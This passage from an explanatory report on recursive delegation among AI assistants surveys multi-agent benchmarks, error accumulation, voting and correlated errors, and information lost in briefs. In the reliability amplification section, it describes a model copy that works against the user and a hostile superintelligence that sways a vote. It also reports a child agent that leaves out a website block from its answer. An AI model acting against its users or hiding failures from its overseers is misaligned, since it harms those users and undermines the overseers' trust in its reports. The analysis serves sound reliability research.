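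Santos gave these five decisions to one worker, to five workers, or to a number in between, and ran each arrangement five times on 40 cases. One worker got 72% right, five got 77%, and both intermediate arrangements got 83%. The intermediate arrangements' lead over five workers was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. The single worker's first error was most often about which country's rules applied. With five workers, the first error was most often in the last decision, which had to combine the others. A single agent with the same token budget as one of the intermediate arrangements scored 6.5 points lower than that arrangement, a gap that could be due to chance.

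### The Google and MIT study

The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and counted eight on the other two, because Anthropic had retired one. Each model worked in five arrangements:

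- A single agent does the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has a parent that divides the work among three children, checks their results, and can send them back to work for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a parent, but the children can also message each other.

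The centralised team is the closest to a recursive assistant. Its children could not delegate, so the study tests only one level of delegation (depth 1).

The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change for teams. In finance, for example, centralised teams averaged 63.1% against 34.9% for single agents, an increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
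|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

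Kim and colleagues read recorded runs to explain the two extremes. A finance question about a merger might involve news reports, company filings and the effect on operations. Three children could research these in parallel, whereas a single agent searched one source after another and covered too little of the material.

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object in the game Minecraft from the materials it holds. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave one child the recipe, another the inventory, and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third child had useful work. The team used up its budget on messages.

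The teams had to split every task, even one that took three steps. A recursive assistant can decide to do such a task itself, so the PlanCraft results show how much a bad delegation policy hurts performance. In addition, the 70% loss was measured on the independent teams, which had no parent.

Kim and colleagues say the computing budgets were matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their settings suggest the match was loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three children in a centralised team could take 45 between them. These teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Part of their gain in finance may therefore come from extra work, while their losses in planning happened despite it.

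#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Beyond that point, the coordination overhead is the same but fewer failures are left to correct. SWE-bench fits this pattern, since single agents solved 52.2% of its tasks and every kind of team did worse on average. But adding agents didn't always help when a single agent scored low. Single agents solved only 34.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and centralised teams solved even fewer.

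Kim and colleagues calculated the threshold from a regression equation they fitted to all 260 results. They divided the estimated effect of adding agents, 0.040, by the estimated rate at which a higher single-agent score reduces that effect, 0.236. This gives 0.17 in the equation's standardised units, which they convert to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

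Results from the same benchmark also tend to resemble each other, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term for the shrinking benefit was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call this effect their most robust finding, but base that on another term. That term shows that scores tend to be higher on tasks where a single agent also does well, which would be true even if extra agents always helped.

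#### How well the equation predicts

Kim and colleagues' equation explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373, where 1 is perfect prediction). A simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

The equation is better for choosing between arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, which came from the same six benchmarks. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

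Teams still helped these newer models. The best team raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, of Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and of Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The gain was smallest for GPT-5.2, which scored highest on its own. This is consistent with the threshold, but three models on one benchmark are weak evidence for it.

#### What "trace-level" error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams, which have no central checking, amplify "trace-level" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents failed on 53.4% of the tasks and no team can fail on more than 100%.

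A trace is the record of a run, including the agents' messages and tool calls. The trace-level figure measures how much extra computation coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the tokens in the traces, with a single agent counting as 1. Their section on errors gives 95% confidence intervals of 14.3 to 20.1 for independent teams and 3.8 to 5.0 for centralised ones, but no formula for recalculating the figures.

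The paper separately defines the ratio of failure rates as "task-level" amplification and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The overall averages give similar or lower values. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the rate of single agents, while centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost exactly the single-agent rate. The trace-level figure also did not help the equation predict success (p = 0.658).

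Factual error counts are better evidence that checking helps. Teams in which a parent or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Yet centralised teams completed 46.3% of all tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the benefit of checking roughly offset the harm from coordination.

### Trials with people

Ought tested task splitting on people several years before these experiments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* examines whether people who don't know the big picture can solve difficult problems through small contributions that need almost no context. In autumn 2018, Ought tried this as a relay, with volunteers working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and a short computer program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive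 whole numbers.

Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left the problem to someone new. They communicated mainly through the notes and code, though Ought also provided a chat for discussing strategy. Ought first reported that 98 volunteers had taken 281 turns and spent about 47 hours on 40 problems, solving four. A later count found 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with still only four problems solved.

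This is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. The volunteers spent an average of 70 minutes on each problem, within the 20 to 90 minutes Ought expected one person to need. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five turns, which gave those chains little chance of success. Some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought had no comparison group of people working by themselves.

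Some of the notes grew to ten pages, so a newcomer could spend the whole turn reading them. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. Volunteers made the most progress when the notes contained a next step that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which people split questions into a tree, as a recursive assistant would. Each session had 7 to 10 participants, who mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours of work in the tree. The participants finished only a few questions in the sessions, though Ought thought they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice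 and time.

These trials show that splitting can work with people, but that it takes beginners much more work. They can't show how much people could do this way with practice, or how many times more work it would then take. The extra work will also be different for language models. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so it would lose less time getting started, but a hidden mistake or an unclear next step could mislead it just as easily.

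### Tokens and time

Anthropic published figures for its own research system, in which a lead agent sends child agents to search the web. An ordinary agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so delegation multiplied an agent's token use by almost four. The overhead appears similar in the Google and MIT study, where centralised teams had about a third as many successes per token as single agents.

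In return, Anthropic reported a large gain in quality. With Claude Opus 4 as the parent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the children, the system scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 alone. But the multi-agent system used more tokens, and Anthropic thinks that is the main reason such systems work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with as many tokens. A single agent might not have been able to use that many, though, because all of its searches would have shared one context window.

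Parallel work also saved time. Anthropic's early agents searched one step at a time. Starting three to five children at once, and letting each use several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. That figure combines both changes, so it overstates what delegation achieved alone. The parent also had to wait for every child in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

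These savings depend on starting a sensible number of children. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic concluded that the system was worth its extra cost only for valuable tasks, and that it was a poor fit at the time for work with many dependencies between agents. It gave the example of coding, where most tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel than research tasks did.

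## How do errors build up, and can redundancy stop them?

Suppose that every assistant in a tree has to do its part correctly for the final answer to be right. If each one errs with probability e, and one assistant's mistakes don't make another's more likely, a tree of N assistants succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ᴺ

With three subtasks per assistant, a tree of depth 3 has 40 assistants and a tree of depth 4 has 121. If each assistant errs 1% of the time, the smaller tree gives a right answer about 67% of the time and the larger one about 30%. For the larger tree to reach 95%, each assistant could err no more than about once in 2,400 tasks. (The 17.2 and 4.4 that Kim and colleagues reported for teams are error amplification factors, not the error rate of a single assistant, so they can't stand in for e here.)

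Mistakes in a real tree are not independent, but Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives limits that hold anyway. The tree's chance of success is at most that of its least reliable assistant, and at least 1 minus the sum of all the error rates. For 40 assistants with error rates of 1%, that means between 60% and 99%. The chance reaches 99% when all the mistakes fall in the same few runs, so it is better for assistants to fail together when there is no redundancy, but worse when they vote.

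### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is too pessimistic when some mistakes don't matter, or when parents catch them. If one of the reviewer's four checkers wrongly clears a bug, the user still gets the other three checkers' findings.

Aksu calculates the value of a check using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A child that errs 1% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. Suppose its parent accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and asks for a new answer whenever it rejects one. The odds among accepted answers are 95/20 = 4.75 times as high, or about 470 to 1, so the error rate falls to about 0.2%. If every assistant's work went through such a check, a tree of 40 assistants would succeed about 92% of the time. The check adds little work, since the parent rejects only about one answer in 17.

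A check is useless if it accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Checks are also less useful when the checker and the child make mistakes for the same reason. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the share of mistakes the checker would normally catch by the chance that a mistake's cause doesn't also affect the checker. A parent that normally catches 80% of mistakes would catch only 40% if half of them had causes that also affected the parent. In the tree of 40, the success rate would then be about 78%, even if the parents never rejected a right answer.

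The formula underestimates the risk of splitting a task because it uses the same error rate for every assistant. Dividing a task and merging the results is often harder than doing one small piece. In the tree of 40 assistants, 13 have to split their task and 27 do not. If the 13 err 5% of the time and the 27 still err 1% of the time, the chance of success drops from 67% to 39%.

A bad split also ruins a whole branch. If one of the root's three children divides its task wrongly, the 12 assistants below it may correctly answer the wrong questions. This happened with the bad briefs for finding the second-smallest number, and checking the children's answers alone would not have revealed the problem.

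### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, measures how damage builds up when a language model repeatedly edits the same document. It introduces DELEGATE-52, a test covering documents from 52 professional fields, including recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. The test pairs every edit with one that undoes it. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each spending category, then merges the files back into one list in date order in a new session.

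A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit. For each kind of document, a program compares the content before and after. It ignores harmless changes, such as 200 g of butter becoming 0.2 kg, but penalises a change to 800 g.

The table gives the percentage of content that the three best of the 19 models preserved. The last column gives the percentage each model would have preserved after ten round trips if every trip had done as much damage as the first.

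| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of about half of the content. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models. Python code was an exception, with an average loss of less than 1%.

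The models did better than the last column predicts, probably because the damage was uneven. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss, while many others were nearly intact. An average over easy and hard documents falls quickly at first, as the hard ones fail, and then more slowly. It still keeps falling, and GPT-5.4 was below 60% after 100 edits.

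DELEGATE-52 tests repetition rather than depth, since one document goes through 20 sessions in a row and no parent writes a brief, checks a result or merges anything. A result from depth 3 passes through only three parents on its way to the root. Even if each parent rewrote it completely, the scores after two or four edits would be a better guide than the scores after 20. Microsoft notes that commercial systems add checks that the test left out. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for handling files and running code, which lowered their final scores by about six points on average, but this was a basic setup. Newer models would probably lose less, since OpenAI's models rose from 15% to 72% on this test in 16 months.

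### Taking a vote

A simple form of redundancy is to give three copies of an assistant the same brief and take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies do. If they err independently, the chance of this is

3e²(1 − e) + e³

Voting cuts an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. With a vote at every position, the tree of 40 succeeds almost 99% of the time and the tree of 121 about 96%.

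Running three copies of each assistant and taking a vote should triple the number of runs, but only if the copies share the same children. If each copy instead splits the task for itself and sends each of its three subtasks to three more copies, every assistant has nine children rather than three, and a tree of depth 3 grows from 40 runs to 2,460. To keep the total at 120, the three copies have to vote on how to split the task, use one set of answers to the subtasks, and vote again on the merged result.

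Voting raises the error rate if each copy is wrong more often than right. With three copies, an error rate of 40% falls to 35%, but an error rate of 60% rises to 65%. Aksu shows that adding more copies moves the error rate towards 0% in the first case and towards 100% in the second.

Votes also lose information as they pass up a tree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways to combine nine yes-or-no votes. In one arrangement, three leads each collect three votes and pass on only the majority verdict. Four wrong votes can then decide the outcome if two fall under each of two leads, whereas a direct count would need five. If each voter errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the arrangement with leads is wrong about 0.23% of the time and the direct count about 0.09%. The leads can avoid this loss by passing on their vote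 counts.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of a model have the same training, and when they vote they also read the same brief, so an ambiguous sentence in the brief or a gap in the model's knowledge can mislead all of them at once.

Anchan and Sen describe a simple case in which all the copies give the same result, right or wrong, with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. As the number of copies grows, the vote's error rate falls towards ρe instead of zero, where e is the error rate of a single copy. If e is 1% and ρ is 0.2, that limit is 0.2%. It applies at every position in the tree, so shared errors alone would spoil about 8% of trees with 40 assistants and 22% of trees with 121, however many copies each vote had.

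The correlation between copies doesn't determine the floor exactly, because it doesn't show how the shared failures cluster. Anchan and Sen give the example of a model that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between copies. The floor would be 0.7% in the simple case above, but other patterns of failure with the same failure rate and correlation could put it anywhere from zero to 3.1%.

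#### How often models fail together

Using different models should help, but often less than people expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether the first implies the second. Each judge was right about two-thirds of the time. Allowing for the difficulty of each item, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

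Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. More judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, too. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

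These items are unusually ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. Other tests have clearer answers, however, and point the same way:

- In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that were each about 82% accurate decided how prediction markets should settle. Independent errors would have given a majority accuracy of about 91%, but the actual figure was 83%.
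- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%.

Another cause of the second result is that a majority vote weights weak and strong models equally. A parent that can identify the best model for a task may do better to use that model alone.

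A vote can't pick the right answer if none of the voters gave it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model, but the gap suggests that checking models in pairs can underestimate how often a whole panel fails together.

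Shared errors have at least two causes, which *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tries to separate. It tests how well models work out what their teammates know, partly through the cooperative card game Hanabi. Some cases are hard for every model, and this alone would make copies of a model fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With Claude Opus 5.5, the model's own quirks raised the rate by a further factor of 1.66, while two weaker models showed no such effect. Using different models avoids these shared quirks, but the models still tend to fail together on the hard cases. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be more strongly correlated.

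A parent can still improve a vote by changing how many copies have to agree. If wrongly approving a payment costs far more than wrongly blocking one, a bare majority is a poor rule for approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) estimated how models' errors are correlated, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Choosing the threshold based on these correlations and the harm from each kind of error reduced the expected loss by about 16% compared with majority voting. This makes the more harmful errors rarer, but it can't help when every copy makes the same error.

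### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano encountered the problem of accumulating errors in 2016, while working on the ideas behind iterated amplification. If an assistant consults ten copies of itself, each of which fails 1% of the time, the combination fails almost 10% of the time. If a new model learns to imitate that combination and consults ten copies of itself, the failure rate grows again. After a few rounds, failure could be nearly certain.

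Christiano wanted to offset this with a second step, which he called *reliability amplification*. It takes an assistant that usually works and produces one of similar ability that fails much less often. Failure here means actively working against the user, not just making a mistake. In his model, each copy fails in this way with probability ε and is trustworthy with probability 1 − ε.

His proposed method uses three copies, which discuss the problem and each propose an action. Each copy then approves or rejects the three proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. The main risk is a single hostile copy, which has a probability of about 3ε, because the probability of two hostile copies is only about 3ε². If the system chose one of the three proposals at random, it would pick the hostile one a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be ε. The method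 therefore depends on the two trustworthy copies recognising good proposals more often than chance.

#### Agreement on open-ended answers

Voting can reduce errors only if the copies with good answers agree on one. In arithmetic they do, because there is only one right number, but a request for a plan may have many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing among the 100 at random. Three copies will probably give three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't recognise that the others' are also good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%.

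A task with several steps makes this harder. Suppose three copies propose different designs for a program, and the vote picks one of them. The reasons behind that design may exist only in the context of the copy that proposed it. If that copy later goes wrong, the other two may not understand the design well enough to take over. Christiano answered that the copies have to build a shared plan that each of them could carry on alone.

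#### Balanced abilities

The copies also have to be about equally capable. Two friendly humans could not safely outvote a hostile superintelligence, because it might persuade them. Even if they rejected all its proposals, it could sway the choice between their own towards one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Copies of one model are usually similar enough in capability, but a panel that mixes strong and weak models may not be.

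#### When both can rise

Voting makes an assistant less capable, since each copy spends part of its time discussing and judging proposals. Splitting makes it more capable but less reliable. Christiano asked whether alternating between the two could make an assistant both more capable and more reliable.

In the best case, redundancy can stop errors from building up if the starting failure rate is low enough. Suppose that a round of splitting multiplies the failure rate by ten, and that a vote then turns a failure rate of x into 3x². Together they turn a starting rate of e into 3(10e)² = 300e², which is lower than e only if e is below 1 in 300. A rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to 3 in 10,000, while a rate of 1 in 100 rises to 3 in 100. If voting reduces capability so much that it takes two rounds of splitting to more than make up for it, the starting rate has to be below about 1 in 30,000.

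A less effective vote might only divide the failure rate by some fixed number R, at a cost of Δ in capability. If splitting adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, both can still rise as long as

Δ′ / log(R′) > Δ / log(R)

Splitting has to add more capability for each unit of reliability it loses than voting removes for each unit it restores. If a split adds 5 points of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a vote removes 2 points and makes failures a quarter as common, then restoring the reliability lost in one split takes about 1.7 votes. Those votes remove 3.3 points, which leaves a net gain of 1.7.

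Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that a method could meet this condition. This remains hard to test because there is no agreed scale for capability. His model also leaves out inputs on which every copy is likely to fail. He treated those as a separate problem, *security amplification*, but for a user they are still shared errors, which a vote among copies does not correct.

### When the vote itself is faulty

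Counting the votes can also introduce errors. If the answers are open-ended, another model usually does the counting, and it may misjudge which answers are equivalent.

The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952, for computers built from unreliable parts. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, set out his argument. Three components each give a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability a. A fourth takes the majority, but with probability ε it reports the opposite. Its output is wrong with probability

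(1 − ε)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + ε((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

The first part covers a wrong majority that the fourth component passes on unchanged, and the second covers a right majority that the component reverses. If ε is 1/6 or more, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below one half.

The effect is clearest over many levels. Suppose the answers at the bottom are all correct and each level above takes a vote of three on the level below. The table shows the error rate that the formula approaches as the tree gets deeper.

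| Error rate of each vote | Error rate after many levels |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% (1/6) or more | 50% |

Voting stops errors from building up if each vote has less than a 1/6 chance of going wrong, although the final answer is never more reliable than the last vote. If that chance is 1/6 or higher, the answer ends up no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's method of building a reliable computer worked only when the components' error rate was below 0.73%. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that the exact limit on the error rate is 1/6, or about 17%, for tree-shaped computations made of three-input components, whatever those components do. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to votes with more inputs, which tolerate more noise. Their formula gives a limit of about 23% for five inputs and 30% for nine.

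These limits apply to yes-or-no answers and independent errors, so they don't carry over exactly to language models. Shared errors make the real limit stricter. But if the answers are short enough to compare exactly, ordinary code can count them with practically no errors.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well voting can prevent errors under favourable conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models that tried to write out a whole solution had failed beyond about six disks, or 63 moves.

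The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate assistant, which was a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The assistant received the current position, the previous move, and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the assistant had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. Its move and the new position then went to the next assistant, so the assistants worked in sequence, like the workers in Ought's iteration.

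For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and the wrong ones all agree, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured, the system would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves without voting. With a lead of two votes, about one move in a million would go wrong, and the system would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time. With a lead of three, about one move in a billion would go wrong, and the system would complete the puzzle about 99.9% of the time. Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so the lead has to grow only slowly as the task gets longer.

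This depends on the steps being small. An assistant that made 1,000 moves at once would get them all right only 37% of the time, and its wrong sequences would rarely match each other. MAKER would have to run many more copies to find enough that agreed, and a single error would waste all 1,000 moves.

#### Throwing away suspicious answers

MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked for another. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, so MAKER didn't try to repair them, as some other systems do. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that it could move a disk from underneath another one, so it found too many legal moves and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

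So few answers were this long that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. More importantly, it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where a wrong answer could win the vote.

It didn't remove shared errors completely. One move took 18 votes to settle. Many copies misread which disk was on top of a pile and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. Luckily, they also disagreed about the resulting position, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer eventually won, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

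#### Why the puzzle suits voting

The strategy was known in advance, so no assistant had to decide how to split the task. Each move had one right answer, short enough for a program to compare exactly, and the next assistant needed only the current position and the previous move. The moves were also so alike that Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate on a small sample and calculate how many votes the whole puzzle would need. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both, a much better result than the panels of judges achieved on harder questions.

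A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, not whether they can devise one. Few tasks that people would give a recursive assistant come with a complete plan.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a small experiment closer to a recursive assistant. To multiply two large numbers, an assistant splits the problem into two simpler ones and says how to combine the results. Other assistants can split those problems again, down to a fixed depth. Several copies propose a split, and others vote on the proposals. The system chooses the merged answers the same way. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six digits. Here too, every subproblem has a single right answer. For a research question or a software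 design, the copies would have to compare plans that differ in wording and in substance. The researchers list such inexact matches among the problems they have yet to solve.

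## What information is lost between assistants?

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, each assistant needed only the current position, the previous move and a fixed rule, so a handoff could include everything that mattered. Most handoffs can't, because by the time a parent delegates, it has usually read files, ruled out some explanations and worked out what the user wants. The child learns only the parts of this that the brief includes. Information is also lost when the child reports back, since it may have read thirty web pages but the parent receives a few paragraphs.

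Leaving information out is also the point of delegating. If every handoff included everything, the child would start with a full context window, and the parent would receive all the text that delegating was meant to keep out of its context.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off for briefs on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches and work with files. Only the context that the parent passed to its children changed. The system answered 86% correctly with a bare instruction, 84% with the parent's entire context, and 96% with context the parent had selected for the subtask. Bare instructions left out clues from earlier steps, while full histories added irrelevant material. The overall scores don't quite match the paper's own breakdown by difficulty, which gives 84%, 84% and 92%. By that breakdown, the system answered four more of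 the 50 questions correctly with selected context, which could be chance.

Models don't always choose the right information to pass on. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests how well 27 models write the briefs for a whole team of agents. In one team, two similar instructions each belonged in a particular agent's brief. The models left them out of the right brief 8–10% of the time and put them into a wrong one 24–27% of the time. In another team, omissions were more common than misplaced instructions. Some models told the agents responsible for the plan to work on the solution file, and the agents responsible for the code to work on the plan.

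### A test with simple questions

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, chose tasks that ought to suit delegation. Each request asked for a few independent facts, such as the release years of five books, the economic growth of four countries, the launch years of four products, or the ages at which people won a particular Nobel Prize. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025, in four set-ups:

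- With no tools, the model answers from memory.
- A single agent can search the web and open pages.
- Under forced delegation, a parent without web access has to send each question to a child that has it.
- Under optional delegation, the parent may also answer from memory.

The parent and its children were copies of the same model, and the parent saw only the children's final answers. Some of the facts dated from before the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the point at which their training data ends, and others from after it. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models and kinds of question.

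| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Forced delegation did no harm on average when the facts were old, but it lowered scores by about nine points when the facts were new. This is likely because a parent can write an accurate brief and recognise a plausible answer only when it already knows something about the book.

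The effect of forced delegation varied widely around the average. It did worse than a single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question type and period, and better in 10. Qwen, the weakest model, gained from it in six of its eight combinations. GPT-5 lost the most. Its accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 89% to 35%, and this drop accounts for more than a third of the average loss on new facts.

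The parent could start two children per fact and each child could search twice, so the delegating systems had up to twice as many searches as the single agent, and a shortage of searches doesn't explain the losses. They had less freedom in using those searches, though, because a child had to answer after two even if the question was hard. The requests were also so short that the single agent's context window probably never came close to filling up, which left little room for delegation's main advantage to make a difference.

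#### A false detail in the brief

The requests about books listed titles without saying that they were books, and parents often guessed from memory what the titles referred to. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked a child for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The child replied 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel the user meant. The child could not have detected the mistake, because it was not given the other four titles on the list.

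Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named a type of work, such as a novel or a film, in up to 98% of its briefs about older books. When it named a type, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones. A single GPT-5 agent also added guesses to its searches about new books, and was right 63% of the time. More importantly, its guess and the search results were in the same context window, so it could compare them.

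A child may follow its brief even when it finds evidence that the brief is wrong. *The Calamity Club* is another 2026 novel, but GPT-5 asked a child for the release year of the most notable film with that title. The child's searches turned up the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the parent gave that year to the user.

Telling parents to add nothing would also remove useful details. For a book called *Sebring*, a parent added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, which helped the child find the right book. The brief about Lord Huron went wrong by presenting a guess as part of the request.

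#### A failure that nobody reports

Many websites block automated visitors. One child that needed a growth rate could not open a page on the World Bank's site for this reason, but did not mention the block in its answer. The parent therefore kept sending out requests that failed for the same reason. A single agent would have seen the error itself and could have tried another source.

When a website refused access during the search for a fact, single agents got the fact right 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Hidden errors may not fully explain this gap, since the refusals didn't affect the same facts in every set-up. But the gap is about twice the overall gap on new facts.

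#### A right answer that the parent rejects

A child running on gpt-oss correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The parent incorrectly recalled 2022 and concluded that the child was wrong. A parent that receives only a year can't tell whether the child read it on the publisher's website or made it up.

Parents disputed only 0.2–0.3% of the correct answers they received. They asked for the same fact again far more often, after 6.4% of correct answers about old facts and 8.8% of those about new ones. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its requests for older growth rates. Distrust therefore wasted a lot of work but can explain only a few of the wrong answers.

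#### Several subtasks in one brief

The parents had instructions to delegate one question at a time, but they sometimes combined several. One child received five book titles at once, with two searches and three page visits for all of them. This brought back the crowded context that delegation should have avoided. Combining questions was most common with gpt-oss under optional delegation, where 4.5% of briefs named more than one item, so it too can have caused only a small part of the losses.

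#### Attempts to fix it

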